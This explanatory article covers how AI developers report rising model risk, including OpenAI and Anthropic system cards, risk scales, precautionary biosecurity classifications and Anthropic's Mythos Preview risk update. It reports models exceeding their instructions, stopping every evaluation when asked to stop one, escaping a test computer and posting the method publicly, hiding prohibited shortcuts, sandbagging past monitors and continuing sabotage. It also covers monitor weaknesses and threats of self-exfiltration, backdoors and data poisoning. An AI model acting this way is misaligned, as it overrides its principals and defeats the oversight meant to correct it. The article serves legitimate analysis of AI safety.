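# How AI developers disclose that a new model carries more risk, and what follows

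## What developers publish at a release and how they rate risk

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released two AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with a safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Its opening summary describes Astra as "our first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement", a category that concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes other unwelcome findings from the same summary. OpenAI saw regressions in the models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adjusted both models in response. In some tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

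Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made comparable statements about several of its releases in 2026. Such statements are the main public evidence of how dangerous a developer believes its newest model is. They are easy to misread because companies spread them over several documents, use scales that do not match, and often put a sentence about what a model can do next to one about how much harm they expect from it.

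### The documents

Release notes are short public texts that announce a model and set out who can use it. Customers and journalists read them, and they mostly cover performance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with slides, spreadsheets, benchmark scores and prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a paragraph on safety near the top. The company reported its best scores to date on an automated audit of the model's behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios, and named two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR.

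The system card is the developer's longer report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day as that announcement, and it includes a result missing from the announcement's opening summary. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent using tools on a computer, without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. This doesn't contradict the result in the summary, which came from a different test.

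*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a short card with each machine-learning model, giving its intended uses and test results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a longer version, called a system card, that covered both the model and the safeguards around it.

System cards change after publication, so anyone quoting one needs to know which version it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and its change log had six entries by September 29. One corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and others added appendices on later products. In October, OpenAI covered another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rather than in a separate card.

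A risk report argues for an overall level of risk across a developer's models, and it need not coincide with a release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses an argument of eight numbered claims to assess the danger that models act harmfully of their own accord. The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists ways the argument could fail. It also covers models that Anthropic had not released, which a system card tied to a launch would not normally cover.

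The safety framework underlies all of these documents. It is the policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write all four kinds of document themselves, now partly under a legal duty, though outside testers contribute some of the results. Researchers, regulators and reporters read them selectively. For example, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the threshold ratings for both new models but not the jailbreak regressions.

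### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and writing code that exploits it. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a capability to cause harm. Misalignment risk is the risk that the model itself takes harmful actions that its developer and users did not intend. Residual risk is whatever remains of either risk once safeguards are in place.

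On September 1, Anthropic released one model in two forms, which shows how capability differs from misuse risk. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Both forms have the same underlying capability, so the misuse risk depends on who can use each one and how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

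A more capable model can be released without being riskier than the last one. Even if the new model could give an attacker more help, the amount an attacker can actually get may stay level or fall if the developer also blocks more of the dangerous requests. OpenAI made a case of this sort in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called the GPT-5.6 models a meaningful step up in cybersecurity and reported that the safeguards on the largest of them, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI expected these safeguards to get in the way of legitimate users at times, and offered a button to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

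The argument depends on how well the safeguards work, and most of the evidence that they work is that nobody has broken them yet. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A longer search provides stronger evidence, but an attacker may still find a jailbreak that the developer missed.

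Developers often test a model with its safeguards off, so test scores need the same care. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card directly on the model, without the classifiers (separate programs that watch for dangerous exchanges) that it uses in the product. In a separate post on its preparations for Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It added that the results came from a special-access configuration and "not the default production configuration". The score is good evidence of what Astra can do, but an ordinary subscriber would not necessarily get the same help.

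Misalignment risk is separate from misuse risk. A filter that blocks customers' requests for attack code does little to stop a model from going beyond its instructions during legitimate work, possibly inside the developer's own network. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra treats the two risks separately. Astra's cyber capability rose, but in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it had also become harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

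OpenAI responded by, among other things, monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools. This is a real safeguard, but it parallels an internal system that reads the model's reasoning, which had become less revealing. OpenAI replies that the evasion appeared mostly when testers instructed the model to evade. Whether that is reassuring depends on how well a model's behaviour under instruction predicts its unprompted behaviour, which these tests cannot establish.

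### The scales

The companies' ratings differ in name and in what they measure. OpenAI and Google rate capability. Anthropic also rates capability for chemical and biological weapons, but it gives the overall risk from misalignment a verbal grade that accounts for its own protections.

| Scale | What it rates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability, separately for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open new ones |
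| Anthropic, CB thresholds | Capability in chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2: could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one |
| Anthropic, verbal grades | Overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | Very low; low |
| Google, critical capability levels | Capability, domain by domain | A separately defined level for each dangerous ability, reached or not reached |

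OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Anthropic's "low" risk rating belong to different scales, so the labels alone don't show that the OpenAI model is more dangerous. The levels also carry duties. A Critical rating, for instance, requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place even for use inside the company, and Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing its risk reports.

The scales are also coarse. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and there is no higher level, so the rating cannot show whether the later model is more dangerous. thezvi made this complaint and judged from the underlying tests that the newer model was moderately more capable. Thresholds can also change between releases. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a model that falls short of a threshold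 in September may have been tested against a different one from its predecessor in the spring.

### Four kinds of statement

Developers disclose higher risk most plainly when they state that a model meets a threshold. OpenAI did this on September 3, when it called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. This claim is specific enough for outsiders to test.

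Sometimes a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a risk threshold, so it acts as though the model has. This is a precautionary classification. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 this way in May 2025, under stricter protections than it had established the model needed. Astra went through a similar stage before its release. OpenAI says it determined that the model *might* reach the Critical level, tightened its security on that basis, and made the firm finding later. A precautionary classification means that tests could no longer confidently place the model below the threshold. It is weaker evidence of danger than a finding that the model has reached the threshold, though the safeguards that follow may be the same.

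The wording does not always make clear which of these a developer means. In July, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's wording differed between its two September cards. It judged that Mythos 5.1 *has* CB-1 capabilities, and three weeks later wrote that it *treats* Opus 5.5 as having them. A developer may write "treat" because it has real doubt, or because it is fairly sure and has no reason to run the tests that would prove it. Only the evidence further down in the card can show which is the case.

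A developer may also rate overall risk higher than before. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not to a jump in ability.

Risk can also change within a single grade, and whether a report shows the change depends on the model chosen for comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 graded the risk "Very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared it with the more capable Claude Fable 5, also graded very low, and reported no new concerning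 alignment properties. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quoted the company's grade as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", a model from earlier in the year. When each card compares a model only with the last one, several in a row can report "no change" after the risk has already risen. The Opus 5.5 card, which states that the risk "remains" low, is an example.

Finally, a developer may report a regression, meaning a worse result than the previous model's on the same safety test. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although OpenAI described the absolute rates as low.

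Regressions vary widely in how much they matter. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the results automatically. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, but only from 0.05% to 0.07%. Unacceptable replies on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, which seems fair for a change of this size. Opus 5.5 ranked last in refusing malicious requests in a test that left out some of Anthropic's safeguards. If those safeguards failed in use, the same conclusion would be much harder to accept for that result.

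### Five questions for each case

One release can contain a finding, a precaution, a higher grade and a regression, so every case that follows covers the same questions. The first is what the developer compared the model with, which may be the previous model, a more capable sibling or a fixed threshold. Even a comparison with the previous model may not use the version that launched, since OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The second is which kind of statement the developer made, because the four kinds deserve different amounts of alarm. Each case also covers who received the model, since the public, paying customers and vetted partners may each get a different form of it, and which safeguards it had, since protections against misuse may not address misalignment.

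It matters who checked a developer's claim, because outside evaluators do not always agree with the developer. In the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, OpenAI's own biology tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements.

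## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: precautionary safeguards in 2025

Anthropic made a precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies worried that their model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Neither claimed to have shown that its model could do this, and both used the same reasoning for later models.

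### Claude Opus 4

In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. In a TIME report, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch of Opus 4 the first real test of that policy. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of protections that a model needed once it reached a certain capability.

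Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. At that level, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and defends its weights against opportunistic theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. ASL-3 protections are meant to withstand sophisticated attackers without state backing.

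According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. When it announced the change, Anthropic explained that its policy also required these protections for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

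Anthropic had chosen ASL-3 before it knew how Opus 4 would perform. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved at tasks used as proxies for weapons work. After launching it, the company decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not it had established a need. It wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice in refining them. Anthropic then found no reason in the Opus 4 tests to loosen the safeguards.

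Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 divides these tests into two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, and a rule-in test can show that the model has crossed it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need trials with people, so Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
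|---|---|---|---|
| People planning how to acquire a bioweapon, compared with a group without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score: acceptable. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5: ruled out. Above 0.8: ruled in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

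In the planning trial, participants in groups of eight to ten each had up to two days to draft a complete plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% ± 13 points in the internet-only group and 63% ± 13 points in the Opus 4 group. Every plan contained critical failures.

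An uplift of 2.53 times is within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, so this result alone would not have triggered ASL-3. But Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to be reassuring. That seems right, because the groups were so small that, with both margins at their extremes, the uplift could be anything from about 1.3 to more than 6 times.

The other evidence was also mixed. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on the first virology task and in the middle range on the second, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would still have stopped many attackers.

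Sonnet 4 also scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, but Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 because it gave people less help in the planning trial and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. So "cannot rule out" was a judgement about all the evidence together. If Anthropic had applied the rule to each test separately, there would have been a case for giving Sonnet 4 the stricter safeguards too.

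The main new safeguard was a set of language models, called classifiers, that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its standard refusal tests with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

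Anthropic aimed these measures at universal jailbreaks and was less concerned about tricks that extract a single fact, because the experts it consulted thought an attacker would need help over a long period and many exchanges. It also offered rewards to researchers who reported universal jailbreaks and let some vetted organisations apply for exemptions from particular blocks.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must now give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because a model's files are very large, this gives the company more time to catch a thief. ASL-3 does not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who already have access to the weights.

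### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and use a person's connected accounts, such as email, to complete a task. Its model belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating. The rating means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

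OpenAI gave a different reason from Anthropic's. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was a little better. If a company judges each small improvement separately, none may look large enough to change the rating, and the company can pass the threshold without noticing. OpenAI therefore decided to count the improvements together.

The improvement was uneven. Eight staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of this sort, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap doesn't apply to biology questions in general. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better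 than earlier OpenAI models.

Seven other specialists each spent three to five hours with the agent. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It also made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. This is better evidence of danger from people with some training than from novices, and OpenAI's threshold is about novices.

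OpenAI ran a test with novices, but they used a version of ChatGPT agent with safeguards, so the scores are evidence about residual risk, not about the model's underlying ability. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, with and without the agent. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

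OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical help with biology that has both good and bad uses. It also added two monitors. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, checks whether a response is safe to show. On a deliberately hard set of examples, some of which an earlier version had missed, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content. About a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users or report them to the police, and it planned a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

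Outside testers found flaws in the agent's safeguards before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, a research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

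Paying subscribers got the agent first. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), list July 17 for the Pro, Plus and Team plans and August 8 for the Enterprise and Edu plans. Some subscribers in the first group had to wait. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* quotes a July 24 post in which OpenAI announced that the rollout to those three plans was complete and apologised for the delay. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Agent*, Pro users could send 400 prompts a month and Plus and Team users 40, and there was no release date for free users. OpenAI's case that the risk was low enough rests on the monitors and bans, not on the order of release.

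### The reasoning behind "cannot rule out"

Under precautionary classification, the developer must either show that the model is safely below the threshold or add the safeguards. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous.

It is harder to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it isn't. A model that fails basic questions about virology is probably not much use to a would-be attacker. Showing danger requires testing whether real novices succeed with the model's help, which may take months. Some models have passed the basic tests but have not yet been tested with novices. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A developer that adds safeguards only after a positive finding has to delay the release or sell the model without them in the meantime.

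Unnecessary safeguards on Opus 4 would have blocked some biologists' legitimate questions and made Anthropic spend more on computing, but omitting necessary ones could have been catastrophic. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that the model didn't need them.

This is a good argument for acting early, but it rests on a limited claim. "We cannot rule it out" describes the developer's tests as much as the model. A developer could truthfully say it about a dangerous model or about a harmless one it had tested badly, so learning later that the model is harmless would not make the original statement wrong.

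The wording can therefore hide a weak test. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence from eight developers. Models had already beaten human experts on most public benchmarks, so another high score was hard to interpret. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme for its planning trial, or even the highest possible score, and Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. They concluded that outsiders largely had to take the companies' results on trust.

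Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and it shares the full assessment with its outside testers. Ho and Berg accepted part of this but objected that the range of a score is unlikely to help a terrorist. Although they learned little from the tests, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out.

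*ChatGPT Agent*, which reviewed OpenAI's system card the week after the launch, similarly criticised OpenAI for not making clear whether it claimed to have the security controls that its framework requires at High. The reviewer thought the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. NTI's *Risky Business* was more favourable, and recommended that other developers follow OpenAI in being willing to classify a model as High without definitive evidence.

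A precaution can also work as marketing, because a model that might help someone build a weapon sounds powerful, and the developer doesn't have to prove that it could. Press coverage can strengthen that impression. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) described the precaution as a warning in its headline. Fortune (2025) told readers that the rating means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, though OpenAI had not established this.

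Marketing is a poor explanation for some of what the companies did, though. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block paying customers, and 5.2% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or related tasks. Ho and Berg thought developers might instead under-report biological capabilities, or test for them too little, to avoid the extra work of safeguards. Both incentives could operate at once. A company may gain from hinting at danger but lose from confirming it, which would make "cannot rule out" convenient wording.

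### A laboratory trial of novices

Most of the tests in 2025 took place on computers, and critics doubted that a model's good answers would help someone who had never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions each in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that together simulate the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

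The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, with the safety classifiers off. ChatGPT agent was not among the models they listed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.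 Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models and could not study between sessions, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over it.

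These results are somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models. They are evidence against the idea that access to a model would quickly turn most beginners into capable virologists, and they suggest that high benchmark scores overstate how much models help beginners in practice. They don't show that the precautions were a mistake. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4, and still could not rule out a moderate effect. Both companies had released newer models by then.

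### How the scales changed

The provisional safeguards soon became standard. When Anthropic updated Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its system card addendum put the main biology tests under the heading of ruling out ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry "similarly to ChatGPT agent". In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

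OpenAI kept its High and Critical levels, while Anthropic changed how it described risk. In 2025, people used "ASL-3" both for a level of capability and for the protections that went with it. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold overlapped with much of the old ASL-3 weapons threshold, and Anthropic graded misalignment risk separately, in words such as "very low". Such a grade commits the company to more, because it requires an estimate that could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic had been able to activate ASL-3 without deciding whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

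## Claude Mythos Preview: very low risk, but higher than before

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, rated the model's misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August.

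Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by then in its third version, requires the company to publish a discussion of this kind when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in that report, so it is the main point of comparison.

### Six ways a model could do harm

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, and how. In this one, the danger comes from Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview. Its staff were using the model to write code, generate data and do research, sometimes with little human involvement. A model with that much access could make a later disaster more likely by tampering with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

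The "very low" grade covers increases in future danger more than immediate damage. Anthropic gave priority to actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3% (invented figures). It counted harmful side effects even if the model did not intend them, but left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

Anthropic worked through six pathways and rated each protection against them as a weak or moderate reason for reassurance.

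| Pathway | What the model would do | Moderate protections | Weak protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research slightly badly, over and over, so that it goes slowly or reaches wrong answers | Model unlikely to try; staff check its work | Monitoring; training that rewards good work |
| Targeted undermining | Spoil a few important safety experiments | Model unlikely to try; monitoring | Staff check its work |
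| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses in Anthropic's software for a later model to use | Model unlikely to try; monitoring; other security | None listed |
| Poisoned training data | Slip material into a future model's training data to give it harmful goals | Model unlikely to try | Data review and monitoring; better safeguards in future |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy a model's weights to an outside computer and run there | Model unlikely to try; limited damage if it succeeded | Monitoring; security on the weights |
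| Rogue internal deployment | Run a copy of itself inside Anthropic without the usual safeguards | Model unlikely to use the copy for harm | Model unlikely to try; monitoring; watching for unexplained use of computing power |

No protection in the table is strong, and monitoring is weak for four of the six pathways. The only moderate protection against the model poisoning training data is that it does not seem inclined to do so.

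Several modest protections can still add up to a strong one. If three protections each failed one time in five (another invented figure), and failed independently, all three would fail together less than 1% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve. A model that can hide bad intentions from testers might also be able to hide bad actions from monitors, and then two of the protections would fail for the same reason.

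### Two judgements

These pathways lead to harm only if the model attempts the action and succeeds. Anthropic estimated the chance of an attempt and the chance of success separately. It based the first estimate mainly on how the model behaved in training, tests and everyday use, and the second on its own monitoring and security.

Because of this separation, the best-behaved model can also carry the most risk. Anthropic did not publish numerical estimates of either chance, so the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

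| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to the model | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harmful attempts per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% |
| Expected successes | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The newer model is three times as risky because it is used three times as much. It attempts harm half as often, but its attempts succeed twice as often, so those two changes cancel out. To bring the risk back to 0.1, the developer would have to cut attempts to one in every 3 million tasks or stop two-thirds of the attempts that now succeed. The table doesn't account for severity, and a more capable model may do more damage each time it succeeds.

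In the system card, Anthropic explained the same point by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Similarly, staff had given Mythos Preview wider access than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it was more reliable.

#### Would it try?

The main behavioural test consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. In each session, one AI model set up a simulated situation and tried to provoke Mythos Preview into bad behaviour, and another model scored the results. Deceptive behaviour and cooperation with misuse had both fallen by more than half since Opus 4.6. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends, and Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could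 measure.

The exception was that the model was sometimes reckless, ignoring its instructions to get around an obstacle to a task. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation running at the company, despite warnings to be careful. In another, a simulated user told it to break out of a closed test computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

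Earlier versions also tried, very rarely, to hide what they had done. One came across an answer by a prohibited method and disguised the fact. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version. It concluded that the model went too far in trying to finish its assigned tasks, and that no version had pursued a hidden aim. An overeager model could still do lasting damage by accident. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would work around a security restriction and leave a permanent weakness behind.

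Two outside tests had less favourable results. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, found that an early version of the model was substantially more aggressive than earlier Claude models when told to maximise profit. Another partner gave an early version a record of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Both tests pushed the model towards bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

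#### Would it succeed?

Anthropic's main protection is an automated system in which Opus 4.6 reads records of what Mythos Preview has done inside the company and flags suspicious behaviour. A second stage removes most of the false alarms, and researchers look at about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The system reviews actions only after they happen, so it helps only with damage that people can undo. A warning the next day may come too late if the model's weights have been stolen.

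A staff member at METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat this system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The current monitor stopped most of the strategies, but the best human-designed one got past it almost every time. Anthropic replied that Mythos Preview did not know about the weaknesses, guessed badly when asked about them, and could not practise against the monitor. It acknowledged that its protections rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". That may be good enough against the model as it was in April, but it would be less reassuring against a successor that was better at guessing.

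Anthropic also argued that the monitors would probably get more than one chance to catch a model that meant harm. If a model decides independently at each of many opportunities, the probability that it attempts harm exactly once is at most about 37%, so there is at least a 63% chance that it either never tries or tries at least twice. But the 63% includes the cases in which the model never tries. A model that averages one attempt has only about a 26% chance of trying at least twice, and if it tries at all, it will more often than not try only once.

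On the first judgement, Anthropic claimed only "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six pathways, which was less than it had for earlier models. The "very low" grade therefore also depends heavily on the second judgement. But both judgements rely on the same tests of how well the model can act in secret. If those tests understate its ability, both judgements are too optimistic.

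### The errors Anthropic admitted

Anthropic reported mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The training error is probably the most serious, because it may have affected the evidence about everything else.

Monitors read the reasoning that Claude models write before they act. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for this reasoning, because the model might learn to write only what scores well. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The error affected training on computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

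Anthropic did not know how much this error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where the model tries to complete a side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning. Previous models almost never succeeded. There is no proof that the error caused the increase, and comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cannot settle the question because the same error affected them.

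Some flawed training tasks also got through Anthropic's checks. Anthropic says that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around limits on its internet access to download data and take a shortcut, and that it succeeded in about 0.01%.

The evaluation failure came just before the model went into wide use inside the company on February 24. Early signs of the model's ability had worried Anthropic enough to hold it back for a 24-hour review, which the company had never done before. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick checks, found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. They missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only once employees were using the model. In a later review, Anthropic found that it had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, and that the short deadline had led people to look for the most blatant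 failures. It wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the early versions.

Monitoring and security also had gaps. The model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage of the monitoring system flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass either on to a researcher. Anthropic had also sometimes set up its closed test computers in ways that might let a model this capable get out.

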